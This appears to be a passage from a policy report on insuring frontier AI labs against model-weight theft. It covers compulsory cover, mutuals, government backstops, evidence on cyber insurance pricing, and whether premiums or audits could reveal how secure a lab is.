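Trout favours compulsory insurance for the few developers at the frontier. Each would need about $2 billion or more of liability cover for named catastrophes, without the usual exclusions for critical infrastructure or for chemical, biological and nuclear harm. Developers could not meet the requirement through a pure captive, an insurer that covers only its parent company. Trout expects that a broader requirement with limits of about $100 million would achieve much less, because insurers would sell many small policies and wait for claims before studying the risk.

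Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6% to 10% of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of such cover. They would probably refuse to sell much more than $500 million. Trout proposes encouraging labs to form a mutual, and threatening them with a joint underwriting association if they don't. Such an association is a pool that regulators can force insurers to join, and it would probably charge more than a mutual.

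At 6% to 10%, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. The invented lab has a 0.1% yearly chance of a catastrophic theft, so insurers would expect to pay an average of $2 million a year in claims for that risk. The cover would include other catastrophes too, but most of the premium would probably go towards capital and uncertainty. A mutual could return unused premiums to its members, which is a good argument for Trout's preference.

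Trout considers three objections:

- Insurers may be unable to price each lab's risk, though, as noted earlier, they can still insist on safeguards. Critics doubt that this does much to improve security.
- Insurers might lobby to weaken liability. Trout cites a study of American liability reforms that found surprisingly little evidence of their influence.
- Private inspection might displace direct regulation, leaving the government without expertise of its own. Trout takes this seriously but notes that insurers have sometimes developed safety measures and then lobbied governments to require them, as they did with airbags.

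The worry about direct regulation seems most important for model theft. Only governments have secret intelligence about foreign spies, and they can require better security before anyone agrees on a premium. Compulsory insurance would also pay victims nothing if a court decided that the lab had taken reasonable care. Trout therefore prefers to combine compulsory insurance with clearer and stricter liability.

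### Who should pay for the worst losses?

The July 2026 report by Trout and colleagues combines several of these structures in layers, with private cover at the bottom and the government at the top. The government could require security measures and charge premiums in return for its backing. It could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of frontier models to help them judge how dangerous a stolen model might be. The proportions of the layers are only illustrative, so the cost to a lab is not yet known.

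*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that the state insure the worst AI risks itself and charge each lab a fee based on its risk. Governments already bear some of this risk, because people would expect them to help after a disaster. A fee would at least make labs pay for it in advance.

The government would then return the fees to the industry for safety research through quadratic financing, a matching scheme that favours projects with many supporters. In the standard version, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. A project would therefore receive $4 million if one lab gave $4 million, but $16 million if four labs gave $1 million each. This could suit research on securing weights, because it helps every lab but each would rather let the others fund it.

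The fee would be hard to set. In the nuclear-style example, the government has a 0.1% chance each year of having to pay its $11.5 billion share, so a fair fee would be $11.5 million per lab. This figure assumes a 5% chance that a theft leads to a catastrophe. At 1% the fee would be $2.3 million, and at 20% it would be $46 million. Labs would lobby for the lowest figure, and the government has no record of claims to use in response. Charging every lab the same fee would repeat the weakness of the US oil-spill fund, which charges a flat tax per barrel. Trout thinks such funds create the worst moral hazard, because careless companies pay no more than careful ones.

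Gregory Allen is more cautious in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS. He wants Congress to prepare a guarantee like the nuclear one but introduce it in stages. A national database of AI incidents would come first, because nobody can decide how large the guarantee should be without data on losses. He also wants state and federal officials to review AI exclusions, and governments to license independent organisations to verify AI systems. Fathom, the non-profit that developed the licensing idea, paid for the research.

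Abraham and Sharkey think the market will solve most of these problems by itself. Allen argues that if they are right, the guarantee would never pay out and so would cost nothing. But Allen underestimates moral hazard, because a promise to pay can make labs less careful long before anyone claims on it.

The plan also fits theft less well than other AI failures. Allen wants the law to define a category of "foundation model failure" that triggers payment, but a stolen model may work exactly as its developer intended. Allen argues that companies can safely share most AI incidents because the reports wouldn't help attackers, but a report on how someone nearly reached the weights could help them.

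Tran objects more generally that state-backed compensation leaves the public with the losses while companies keep the profits. This objection is strongest against a free guarantee and weaker against one that pays only after a large layer of the labs' own money runs out. For model theft, that industry layer seems the most useful part of the nuclear scheme, because it gives the labs, which understand the risk best, a reason to check one another's security.

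The table compares the five structures. The tail is the part of a very large loss that exceeds everyone else's share.

| Structure | Who pays in | What triggers payment | Who bears the tail | Criterion it relaxes | Main problem with weight theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captive | One lab | A claim under the lab's own policy | The lab, then its victims | Assessable probability | The money is still the lab's |
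| Mutual | Several labs | A member's covered loss | The members up to the limit, then victims | Affordable premium and assessable probability | Rivals must reveal their security, and spies may rob them all |
| Catastrophe bond | The lab pays a coupon and investors supply the money | A court award, a defined event or industry-wide losses | Investors up to the bond's value, then victims | Bounded maximum | Discovery may come after the bond ends |
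| Fixed-sum cover | Usually the lab | Confirmation of a defined event | The lab and its victims | Assessable size of loss | Nobody may be able to confirm a secret theft |
| Government layer | Labs through fees, or taxpayers and other policyholders | Losses above private cover, or official certification | Taxpayers, up to any legal cap | Independent losses and bounded maximum | The legal trigger may not include theft |

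## Do cyber insurance prices reflect how secure the buyer is?

A mutual insurer, a compulsory policy or a government fee would reward a lab for better security only if more secure labs paid less. Cyber insurers have covered ordinary companies since the 1990s, but in their price schedules a company's size still affects its premium far more than its security does. Insurers have, however, become stricter about which companies they will cover.

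### How insurers calculate a premium

Insurers in the US admitted market must file their policies and pricing formulas with state regulators, and these filings are public. *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) examined 235 filings from New York, Pennsylvania and California, dated 2007 to 2017, and found 69 distinct price schedules.

Nineteen of the schedules used flat rates, which mostly did not account for differences between customers. Romanosky and colleagues presented slides that include one of these schedules, for small businesses. The insurer estimated a 0.2% yearly chance of a computer attack and an average cost of $49,800, so its expected loss was about $100 a year. It charged $153, a margin of 35%.

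The other 50 schedules started with a base rate that rose with the customer's revenue or assets. The insurer then multiplied this rate by several factors:

**premium = base rate × industry factor × retention factor × limit factor × security factors**

Khalili, Liu and Romanosky's *Embracing and Controlling Risk Dependency in Cyber-insurance Policy Underwriting* works through an example from a Chubb schedule. A technology company with $6 million of revenue wants $2.5 million of cover above a $100,000 retention.

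| Step | Factor | Premium so far |
|---|---:|---:|
| Base rate for revenue of $5–10 million | | $7,500 |
| Technology company | 1.2 | $9,000 |
| Retention of $100,000 instead of $25,000 | 0.87 | $7,830 |
| Limit of $2.5 million instead of $1 million | 1.865 | $14,603 |
| Extra cover for breach notices and crisis management | plus 17% of the base rate | $15,878 |

The price rises more slowly than the coverage limit because large losses are rarer than small ones. In the Chubb schedule, $25 million of cover costs about nine times as much as $1 million of cover.

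### How much does security change the price?

The worked example has no adjustment for security, but 39 of the 69 schedules used customers' answers to security questions. In one California filing, the insurer asked whether the company had a written security policy and whether it reviewed that policy at least once a year. The insurer applied a factor of 0.80 to 0.90 if both answers were yes, 0.95 to 1.05 if one was, and 1.10 to 1.20 if neither was.

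Applying these factors to the technology company's $14,603 would give a premium between $11,682 and $17,524. Moving from the worst score to the best would save it about $5,800 a year, too little to pay for a part-time security engineer.

Cyber insurance prices depend much more on the buyer's size than on its security. *The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution* (Woods, Moore and Simpson, 2021) examined 26 pricing schedules filed in California. Underwriters could often use their discretion to multiply a price by between 0.75 and 1.25, whereas some insurers charged large companies 100 times as much as small ones.

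| Difference between two customers | Lowest | Highest | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Answers to the two security questions | 0.80 | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| Industry, in the Chubb schedule | 0.85 | 1.20 | 1.4 |
| Revenue of $5–10 million or $10–100 billion, in the Chubb example | $7,500 | $52,000 | 7 |
| Revenue, at the insurers with the widest range | | | 100 |

This comparison somewhat understates the role of security, because an insurer may multiply several security factors together. Another California insurer had separate factors for security infrastructure, governance and payment-card controls. If each ranged from 0.8 to 1.2, a company with the worst score on all three would pay 3.4 times as much as one with the best, though few companies would be at either extreme.

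A large adjustment for size can be reasonable, since a bigger company usually has more records to lose and more income to interrupt. But insurers often had little evidence for any of their factors. In 56 of the filings, they explained their prices to the regulator. Some relied on outside surveys or their underwriters' experience, while others copied competitors, borrowed figures from other kinds of insurance or appeared to guess. One based its cyber loss trend on ten years of claims against people who manage pensions and other funds. Another admitted that it hadn't had any claims in three years.

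Woods and colleagues tried to infer insurers' expected losses from 6,828 prices. They left security out of the calculation by setting its factors to 1, because the right values depended on each underwriter's judgement. The insurers' base premiums for cyber liability still ranged from $1,196 to $21,084, although the policies also differed in what they covered. A company could therefore change its premium more by switching insurers than by improving its security.

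### Why might prices stay crude?

In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. Officials hoped that insurers would reward good security with discounts, as they do for sprinklers and smoke detectors. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that insurers never did this and will do no better with AI.

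They argue first that insurers have poor data. For years, American companies had to disclose breaches of personal information but not most other attacks, so insurers couldn't tell how often those attacks happened or what they cost. Claims data also goes out of date as attackers change their methods.

Insurers also struggle to tell how secure a customer is. They rely mainly on long questionnaires, which can show that a company encrypts its data but not whether it does so properly. A company may truthfully say it uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, but have forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts.

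An insurer could send experts to check a customer's security, but competition discourages this. Inspections are expensive, and customers and brokers dislike them. An insurer that insists on one may lose the sale to a rival with a shorter application form. Most insurers therefore set prices mainly by revenue and industry, according to Schwarcz and Wolff. Customers then have little financial reason to improve their security.

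*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), also by Schwarcz and Wolff, explains why insurers don't learn more from their own claims. After a breach, the insurer often supplies a lawyer to oversee the investigation. The lawyer may not want anyone to record which safeguards failed, because the victims could use that record in court. The insurer then pays the claim without finding out what would have prevented the breach.

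Other research supports much of this. The questionnaires that Romanosky and colleagues collected had a median of 26 questions. They usually covered whether a company had a security policy but not what was in it, and only one questionnaire covered the security budget. Woods and Moore, in *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?*, interviewed nine underwriters in the Lloyd's market. They describe a "race to the bottom" in which brokers steer customers to the insurers with the easiest applications. Brokers usually earn a percentage of the premium, so they also have little reason to seek a cheaper policy with stricter security terms.

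*Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026), written for the Geneva Association, found that most insurers still struggle to assess cyber risk accurately, partly because they see little of their clients' internal systems. It also found that some clients avoid insurers' free security services because they fear that sharing information will raise their premiums. The association's members are the chief executives of insurers and reinsurers, so it has an interest in promoting cyber insurance, which makes these admissions more credible.

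In theory, an insurer can profit from rewarding security. Khalili and colleagues modelled an insurer that covers both a service provider and a customer that depends on it. The provider starts with a 5% chance of a breach and spends any discount on better security. If the insurer considers only the provider's own claims, the best discount reduces the chance to about 0.30%. If it also considers the customer's claims, it offers a larger discount and the chance falls to about 0.24%.

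However, taking the customer into account raises the insurer's expected profit by only $852, from $48,629 to $49,481. In the model, the insurer can measure the provider's security at no cost. A proper inspection would probably cost more than $852, which supports Schwarcz and Wolff's point about expensive assessments.

### What changed after the ransomware losses?

Ransomware claims rose sharply in 2019 and 2020, and insurers hadn't expected the increase. Schwarcz and Wolff say insurers doubled or tripled premiums for many customers. Total cyber premiums worldwide grew by 27% a year from 2014 to 2022. With the effect of price changes removed, Pain and Romanosky put the growth at only 7% a year. These rates imply that the price of similar cover roughly quadrupled. It then fell by about a fifth from 2022 to 2025.

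A company whose security never changed would therefore have paid several times as much in 2022 as in 2014. The later fall in prices doesn't seem to reflect lower risk, either. Total US cyber premiums fell to $9.14 billion while claims rose by 40%, according to figures from the rating agency AM Best cited in *Top 3 Cyber Insurance Incident Claims* (Alger, 2026).

The more lasting change was in what insurers required. Computer Weekly's *Prioritise automated hardening over traditional cyber controls, says report* lists the three tools they most commonly demanded: multi-factor authentication, endpoint detection and response (software that watches laptops and servers for signs of an intruder), and privileged access management (which restricts the use of administrator accounts).

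According to hyperexponential's *Cyber Insurance Pricing Guide*, multi-factor authentication, endpoint detection and offline backups used to earn buyers discounts, but most cyber insurers now won't offer cover without them. The company sells pricing software to insurers, so it should know how they set prices, though it has a product to promote.

If this is right, small discounts are weaker evidence against insurers than they first appear. An insurer that accepts only companies with multi-factor authentication can't vary its prices by whether a customer has it. The schedules that Romanosky and colleagues studied end in 2017, before this change. But a minimum requirement, unlike a discount, gives a company no reason to exceed it.

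Some insurers also no longer rely only on questionnaires. Coalition says it scans the internet for weaknesses in its customers' systems, uses the results to set prices and tells customers what to fix. Scans give insurers evidence that doesn't depend on a company's own account of its security, but they cover only internet-facing systems.

### Do more secure companies make fewer claims?

Several studies have found that cyber insurance prices reflect how secure the buyer is, but most come from companies that sell insurance or security ratings. The best-known is by Marsh McLennan (2023), a broker that also advises companies on security. Marsh matched its records of cyber incidents with hundreds of questionnaires in which companies assessed their own security. It reported that companies with automated hardening, which applies secure settings to servers and other systems, were nearly six times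 less likely to have an incident than those without it.

None of the three tools that insurers most often demanded came close to that result. If hardening makes incidents six times less likely, a 1.5-fold price range is far too narrow. But the comparison can't show how much of the difference hardening caused. Suppose 100 well-run companies each have a 2% chance of an incident and 100 badly run ones each have a 12% chance. If only the well-run companies use hardening, it will appear to make incidents six times less likely even if it does nothing.

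Marsh McLennan repeated the exercise in 2025 using claims records. Recamara's *Incident response planning linked to fewer cyber insurance claims* reported that companies that rehearsed their response to an attack were 13% less likely to have a serious incident. Incident planning ranked fourth of 12 controls, behind endpoint detection and two others. The study also found that it matters how thoroughly a company installs a control. Endpoint detection, for example, seems to work best when it runs on a high percentage of devices, according to Insurance Portal. This supports Schwarcz and Wolff's complaint that a yes-or-no question leaves out too much.

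Outside scans don't rely on companies to assess their own security. Bitsight's *Make better cybersecurity decisions with trusted data analytics* describes a study in which Marsh McLennan compared thousands of organisations that had suffered incidents with others that hadn't, and found that 14 of Bitsight's measures of security correlated with incidents. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re also linked Bitsight's data to insurance claims, and found that companies that fixed software flaws quickly had fewer incidents (Insurance Business' *Gallagher Re study links cybersecurity gaps to higher insurance claims*). Bitsight sells this data to insurers, so a replication by independent researchers would be stronger evidence than either study.

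An insurer can use patching speed to set prices even if fast patching is merely a sign of a competent company, because pricing only requires predicting claims. But requiring companies to patch quickly will prevent attacks only if the patching itself does. The studies are therefore better evidence that insurers could track security than that they improve it.

Overall claims don't show a clear improvement either. At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* shows that the insurer's customers filed claims 50% more often in 2025 than in 2021, and that the average claim reached a record $221,000. Attackers may have become more active over that period, and claims might have risen even faster without the new requirements.

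### Price, conditions and refusal

An insurer worried about a company's security can charge it more, require changes, or refuse to cover it. The evidence that insurers do this is weakest for price. Price adjustments for security are small and often rest on judgement, and changes across the whole market can outweigh them.

The best evidence that insurers influence security concerns the conditions they set for cover, though it is only moderately good. Insurers require specific security controls, and companies with several of them have fewer incidents. A company that needs cover must comply even if the work costs more than the discount would save. It is unclear how many companies would have bought the same tools anyway after watching ransomware shut down their competitors. Conditions also influence only companies that want insurance, a share that Pain and Romanosky put at 60–70% of large companies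 in North America and Europe, but only 10–20% of companies with revenue of $10 million to $100 million.

Enforcement is another weakness. Woods and Moore found that policies rarely obliged customers to maintain their security after buying cover. They describe one exception, in which Columbia Casualty refused to pay Cottage Health System because it had left factory settings in place and failed to install security updates, despite what it had said in its application. Such refusals seem to be rare. The Geneva Association (2026) cites a global study in which 92% of customers' reported losses fell within their cover, which suggests that a careless company will usually be paid.

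Refusing cover should put the most pressure on a company to improve its security, but there is little public evidence of how often insurers do it or whether it works. Insurers don't usually publish refusals, and a broker can take the application to a less strict insurer. An insurer may also refuse a secure company to limit its exposure to losses that could hit many clients at once. If several insurers each inspected a company and refused it over its security, that would be much stronger evidence of poor security than one refusal.

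### Large companies and skilled attackers

Most of this evidence comes from ordinary companies facing criminals, who can choose among many victims. If a gang attacks the five weakest of 100 companies, a company can protect itself by getting out of the bottom five. This doesn't work against an intelligence agency that wants one particular company's files. Claims data would also miss most successful spying.

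Basic security controls still matter for large companies. Pain and Romanosky cite six breaches in 2024 that each affected at least 100 million people, and multi-factor authentication could have prevented four of them. Insurance conditions that require such controls should help against the lower levels of RAND's scale of attackers, but they weren't designed to stop a state with 1,000 specialists. They may also not address attacks through suppliers, which rose from 10.9% of incidents in 2020 to 23.3% in 2024. One underwriter told Woods and Moore that a company could buy cover without naming the suppliers it depended on.

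The financial incentive to improve security is also weaker for a large company. At the Chubb rates, $25 million of cover for a company with $10 billion of annual revenue would cost about $464,000 before other adjustments. Lowering a security factor from 1.2 to 0.8 would save the company about $186,000, which is less than it takes in every ten minutes.

Insurers assess large customers differently. Woods and Moore found that brokers often arrange meetings with underwriters instead of using a questionnaire, and some Swedish insurers thought discounts suited bigger clients better. A good underwriter might learn more from an hour with a company's security chief than from 26 written answers. But the underwriters said they judged security as a whole and couldn't quantify any single control, so two of them could set different prices after the same meeting. Scans can't fully assess a company with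 a few exceptionally valuable files, such as an AI lab, because they can find an outdated web server but not which employees can copy those files.

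## Would an insurer's price show how secure an AI lab is?

Regulators, investors and customers usually can't check how well a frontier lab guards its weights. An insurer might be able to, and it would lose money if it misjudged what it found. Outsiders could then infer the lab's security from the price of its insurance, without seeing any secrets. This could be useful even if the cover were far too small to compensate victims. Premiums for ordinary companies depend mostly on size, but insurers may look more closely at a lab with hundreds of millions of dollars of cover. Industry insiders told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention.

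A useful price signal needs four things:

1. The insurer pays when the lab's security fails.
2. The insurer can inspect the lab well enough to judge its security.
3. The insurer charges labs different prices because of what it finds.
4. Outsiders can see the prices in a form that lets them compare labs.

### Do frontier labs meet the conditions?

Labs only partly meet the first condition. A standard cyber policy pays for some consequences of a theft but not for the value of the weights, and it may exclude theft by a state. The insurer has no reason to charge for losses it doesn't cover. The richest developers may not need an outside insurer. Trout expects that even if the law required insurance, they would use captives (insurers they own) unless it barred them from doing so. The premium would then be a payment from one part of a company to another.

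Insurers could in principle inspect labs, since they often give large customers safety audits and continuing technical advice. But labs restrict access to some models, and benchmark scores are a poor substitute for inspection. The best models now score close to the maximum on several benchmarks, according to Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026), which summarises a report from the broker Gallagher Re.

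Insurers may also be too easily satisfied. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The two surveys had different questions and respondents, so the comparison is only weak evidence that underwriters are overconfident.

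Even an insurer that inspects a lab well may change its price for reasons unrelated to the lab's security. Trout notes that insurers entering a new market sometimes underprice coverage to win customers and collect data on losses faster than their rivals. A lab's premium could therefore halve because a new insurer wanted its business, even if its security hadn't improved.

The fourth condition is the furthest from being met. Labs rarely publish their premiums, and the best-known figure for OpenAI's insurance is a coverage limit, which is disputed. Insurers in the US admitted market file their prices with regulators, but Trout expects specialist insurers outside that market to cover such new risks first, and they generally don't have to file prices.

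A published premium would still be hard to interpret. Suppose two labs each pay $3 million for $300 million of cover, but one has a $10 million retention and the other a $100 million retention. The lab with the higher retention pays the same premium but bears more of a large loss itself, which could mean that its insurer considers it riskier or that its policy has fewer exclusions.

### Two labs with the same premium

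Suppose one lab has a 1% yearly chance of a theft and another has a 4% chance. Each has a 0.5% chance of a theft by criminals, insiders or other non-state attackers, so the difference comes from state attackers. The insurer pays $300 million after any theft the policy covers. The fair premiums below include only the expected insured loss, not expenses or the cost of capital.

| | Safer lab | Riskier lab |
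|---|---:|---:|
| Yearly chance of theft by non-state attackers | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Yearly chance of theft by a state | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| Fair premium if the policy excludes state theft | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Extra premium to include state theft | $1.5 million | $10.5 million |
| Fair premium if the policy covers both | $3 million | $12 million |

With the exclusion, both labs pay $1.5 million, although one is seven times as likely to lose its weights to a state. The insurer has correctly priced the only risk it agreed to bear. The price could even make the riskier lab look safer. If that lab were slightly better at stopping ordinary criminals, with a 0.4% chance of a non-state theft, its fair premium would be 20% lower than the safer lab's.

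In practice, some of the state risk might still affect the price, because the insurer has to prove that a state was responsible. If it couldn't prove this for a fifth of state thefts, the fair premiums would be $1.8 million and $3.6 million. An outsider would then see one premium twice as high as the other, although the risk is four times as high.

The cost of capital also makes prices vary less than risks. With a capital cost of $24 million a year, the labs would pay $27 million and $36 million for the policy without the exclusion, so one would pay only a third more than the other.

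### How much inspection can a premium pay for?

An insurer with many unrelated risks needs less capital for each, so it might charge both labs $3 million for the policy that excludes state theft. That premium is twice the expected loss and 1% of the limit. According to Trout's figures, cyber premiums are typically 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit, and occasionally ten times as much for very large and complex customers.

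If the insurer spends 10% of the premium on inspection, it has $300,000 to examine the lab. A full security audit of a frontier lab seems to have no public price. The nearest published figure is for a much simpler task, running one set of benchmarks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which cost just under $5,000 according to Risk & Insurance. The insurer could afford about 60 such runs, but they wouldn't test how well the lab protects its servers.

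RAND's estimates of attackers' budgets are a better guide to what $300,000 can buy. That is 30 times the $10,000 RAND assumed for a capable professional working alone, but less than a third of a crime syndicate's $1 million and 3% of a standard state operation's $10 million. An inspector can do more than a thief with the same money, because the lab can provide documents, interviews and network access. Even so, $300,000 is too little to imitate a state attack realistically. If six insurers shared the tower and premium equally, each would have $50,000 unless they agreed on a joint inspection.

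The results of an inspection would also go out of date quickly. Gallagher Re's report cites data showing that the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first use in an attack fell from more than two years in 2018 to about ten hours in 2026. An inspector can check whether a lab has a good system for fixing flaws, but can't tell whether the lab will fix the next flaw in time.

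An insurer might spend more than 10% if the information were valuable enough. With state theft included, an insurer that confused the two labs would misprice a policy by $9 million a year, so even a $3 million inspection could be worthwhile. But if the limit were $10 million instead of $300 million, the fair premiums would differ by only $300,000. And if the policy excluded state theft, the insurer would gain nothing from studying the labs' defences against states. Small limits and exclusions therefore give the insurer less reason to inspect a lab, which makes its price a weaker sign of the lab's security.

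Competition is a further problem. Trout notes that after one insurer has paid to make a customer safer, a rival that didn't pay can offer that customer a lower price. A single specialist insurer for all the labs would avoid this, but outsiders would then have only one insurer's opinion to rely on.

### Could insurance make labs more careful anyway?

Insurance might improve a lab's security even if outsiders learned nothing from the price. Trout's model starts from the efficient level of care, at which another dollar spent on precautions would prevent exactly a dollar of harm. Competition, overconfidence and limited assets often reduce companies' care below that level, and moral hazard from insurance reduces it further. The insurer's efforts to prevent losses, such as inspections, policy conditions and safety research, raise it again.

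Suppose the efficient level of care is 100 on some scale, and an uninsured lab takes 60. Moral hazard from being insured lowers that to 50. If the insurer's efforts add 25, the lab ends at 75 and insurance has made it safer. If they add only 5, the lab ends at 55 and is less careful than it was without insurance. Trout calls the first result a net regulatory effect and the second a net hazard effect.

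A higher limit strengthens both forces because it shifts more of the potential loss from the lab to the insurer. Trout cites studies of pollution insurance in which cover for small, frequent accidents sometimes made companies less careful, while cover for catastrophic ones, such as large oil spills, seemed to make them more careful. Like those catastrophes, model theft is rare and expensive. But Trout acknowledges that insurers find it harder to prevent deliberate crimes, partly because criminals may just choose another target when a company improves its security.

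Trout replies to Schwarcz and Wolff that even crude prices can restrain risky activity. This argument depends on the difference between activity and care. In driving, activity is how many miles someone drives, and care is how safely they drive them. An insurer that can't observe the driving can still charge by the mile. Similarly, it could charge a lab $500,000 a year for each additional data centre that holds a copy of the weights. The lab might then keep fewer copies, even though the insurer couldn't judge each site's security.

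This is a good reply, but the sums are small for the largest labs. Anthropic took in $3 million about every 23 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Even the $120 million to $200 million a year that Trout's compulsory cover might cost is only about a day of its revenue. Outsiders also learn little from a crude price. If it depends on the number of data centres, they learn only how many the lab uses, which the lab could disclose itself.

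### Which policy terms would reveal more than the price?

The extra price for removing the state-attack exclusion would be the most informative number in the two-lab example, at $1.5 million for one lab and $10.5 million for the other. It would separate the risk of state attacks, which outsiders most want to know about, from the rest of the premium. However, an insurer would have to be willing to sell this cover and able to tell the labs apart. If it charged every lab the same $10 million because it knew nothing about state attacks, the price would reflect only the insurer's caution.

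A lab's choice of retention could also indicate how secure it is, because the lab knows more about its own security than the insurer does. Suppose the policy covers state theft, and the insurer offers $2 million off the premium if a lab raises its retention from $10 million to $100 million. The lab would then bear another $90 million of each theft. The safer lab should accept, because this would cost it an average of $900,000 a year, while the riskier lab should refuse because it would lose an average of $3.6 million.

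There is some evidence that customers sort themselves this way. Trout cites an American study in which safer drivers were more likely to let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount, and then became 30% safer still. But a lab may also accept a high retention because it can easily afford the loss or because it underestimates its risk.

A warranty in an insurance policy is a promise by the policyholder, for example that it encrypts every copy of its model weights. A lab that gives a false warranty risks losing its cover. A promise to the lab's own customers would be more visible. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist describe how Microsoft promised in late 2023 to protect customers from copyright claims over its AI tools, and companies including OpenAI and Adobe made similar promises within months. They regard these promises as credible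 signals of quality. A lab could similarly promise to pay its customers a fixed sum if an intruder altered the model they were using.

A published list of the controls an insurer requires would be easier to understand than its price. It would show that an insured lab had agreed to certain minimum protections, but not whether it went beyond them. In *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, Riedenstein (2025) argues that insurers' reluctance to cover AI could push the industry towards clearer safety standards, as it did with multi-factor authentication. Such reluctance may put pressure on the whole industry, but it isn't evidence about any one lab. Mosaic, one of the insurers Riedenstein mentions, was wary because it saw AI as too much of a "black box". As with ordinary companies, an insurer's refusal to cover a lab is informative only if the insurer inspected the lab and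 refused because of its security.

### Would an audit be better evidence?

An outside assessor could examine the lab's security directly. RAND's report on model weights defines five security levels, one for each of its five levels of attacker. An assessor could conclude that one lab would probably stop a crime syndicate but not a standard state operation, and that another would probably stop both. The premiums in the example don't show this difference. The assessor could publish the lab's level and the date of the assessment without describing the weaknesses it found. RAND doesn't certify labs, so a lab or a government would have to pay someone else to do it.

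AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that AIUC launched in 2025, already has paid auditors. A company seeking the certificate first chooses which of its agents to submit, and the process usually takes four to eight weeks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. AIUC helps the company fix any gaps and tests the agents for problems such as prompt injection, data leakage and harmful output. A separate firm then audits them. One of these firms, Schellman, says it acts only as an independent assessor, not as a consultant. Another, Sensiba, says auditors must review production code, configuration and logs, and that each agent faces thousands of hostile prompts. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter.

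This is a much closer examination than a questionnaire, but it mostly covers a different risk. A lab's customer-service agent could resist every hostile prompt while an employee copied the underlying model's weights onto a hard drive. AIUC also has a conflict of interest, because it wrote the standard, helps companies meet it, runs the tests and sells the insurance. The separate auditor reduces this conflict, but the audited company is still its customer.

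Outsiders mainly hear about companies that earn the certificate, because those that fail have no reason to announce it. Fieldguide, which makes AI software for accountants, issued a press release when it passed (Fieldguide, 2026). The certificate also doesn't show whether its holder passed easily or barely.

The newest assessors will be the outside auditors that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire by 31 December 2026. The companies made the underlying commitments in a voluntary accord with the White House in September. Each auditor must assess whether a company's controls work and report to an independent committee of its board, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing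 their work.

These audits may not examine weight security. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the White House wants the auditors "to monitor model safety", and the controls it describes are meant to stop models from getting into other systems in unexpected ways. A lab could have those controls and still be vulnerable to weight theft. The deadlines also don't require anyone to publish the auditors' findings. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the accord's terms as "police yourselves".

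| Assessor | What it examines | Who pays | What outsiders see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | The risks its policy covers | The lab, through its premium | Usually nothing |
| Security-level assessor | Which attackers the lab could stop | The lab or a government | A level and a date, if the contract allows it |
| AIUC-1 auditor | Chosen AI agents and the controls around them | The company seeking the certificate | The certificate, if the company announces it |
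| Auditor under the White House accord | Whether the lab's safety controls work | The lab | Nothing, unless the lab chooses to publish |

### The case for the price

The lab pays the assessor in nearly every row of the table, but only the insurer must pay out after a theft. An auditor that is too lenient keeps its fee and risks mainly its reputation, while an insurer that charges $3 million a year loses a hundred years of premiums if it pays a $300 million claim. Trout, Dattani and Kvist argue that insurers have a financial interest in measuring risk accurately, and this is the best reason to pay attention to their prices.

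Unlike a detailed audit report, a price can summarise an insurer's confidential evidence about locks, staff and software without helping a thief. It can also show a difference in security between two labs that hold the same certificate. Changes in the price may be more informative than the price itself. If premiums rise by 20% at every lab, insurers may just need a higher return on their capital, but if one lab's premium rises by 80% while its cover stays the same, investors should ask why.

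However, Trout, Dattani and Kvist concede that insurers still lack sophisticated risk models for frontier AI, and that without them insurance can't do much to signal quality. All three had ties to AIUC, which is developing such models. Their historical examples also support publishing test results more than prices. American insurers funded Underwriters' Laboratories, which certified electrical products. They also funded a road-safety institute that rates how well cars protect people in a crash, and car buyers can look up those ratings without knowing anyone's premium.

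### What would make the price useful?

Insurers would first have to quote for the same policy at every lab. The policy could be the fixed-sum cover described earlier, which pays $100 million after any confirmed theft, whoever the thief was. If investigators could confirm every theft, the expected payment would be $1 million a year for the safer lab in the example and $4 million for the riskier one. Each insurer would have to publish its estimate of the expected payment separately from its expenses and cost of capital. It would also have to sell some cover at the quoted price, because otherwise it would lose no money if the quote was wrong.

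The premium on such a policy might not pay for a good inspection. The labs could jointly fund one, or a government could, and give the results to several insurers, who would quote independently. If their quotes were close, outsiders could trust them more, although the insurers might all have made the same mistake.

An accurate public ranking would show thieves which lab was the weakest. Criminal gangs may not already know this, though a leading intelligence agency might. That risk is a good reason to give the prices to a regulator in confidence, at least until a lab has had time to improve.

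A regulator with the power to inspect labs has the least need for an insurer's price, but could use it to check other evidence. For example, if a lab passed its audit but was quoted three times as much as its competitors, the regulator could look at that lab again.

Investors have more use for an insurer's price, because they bear the lab's own losses. A lab that sells shares to the public could disclose its premium, limit, retention and main exclusions each year. Even without a standard policy, investors could then see when an insurer had raised the retention or added an exclusion for stolen weights.

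A lab's customers have more to fear from the alteration of its model than from its theft. They would need a separate price for cover against alteration, and an insurer could set one only if it could check whether the model was still the one the lab had trained.
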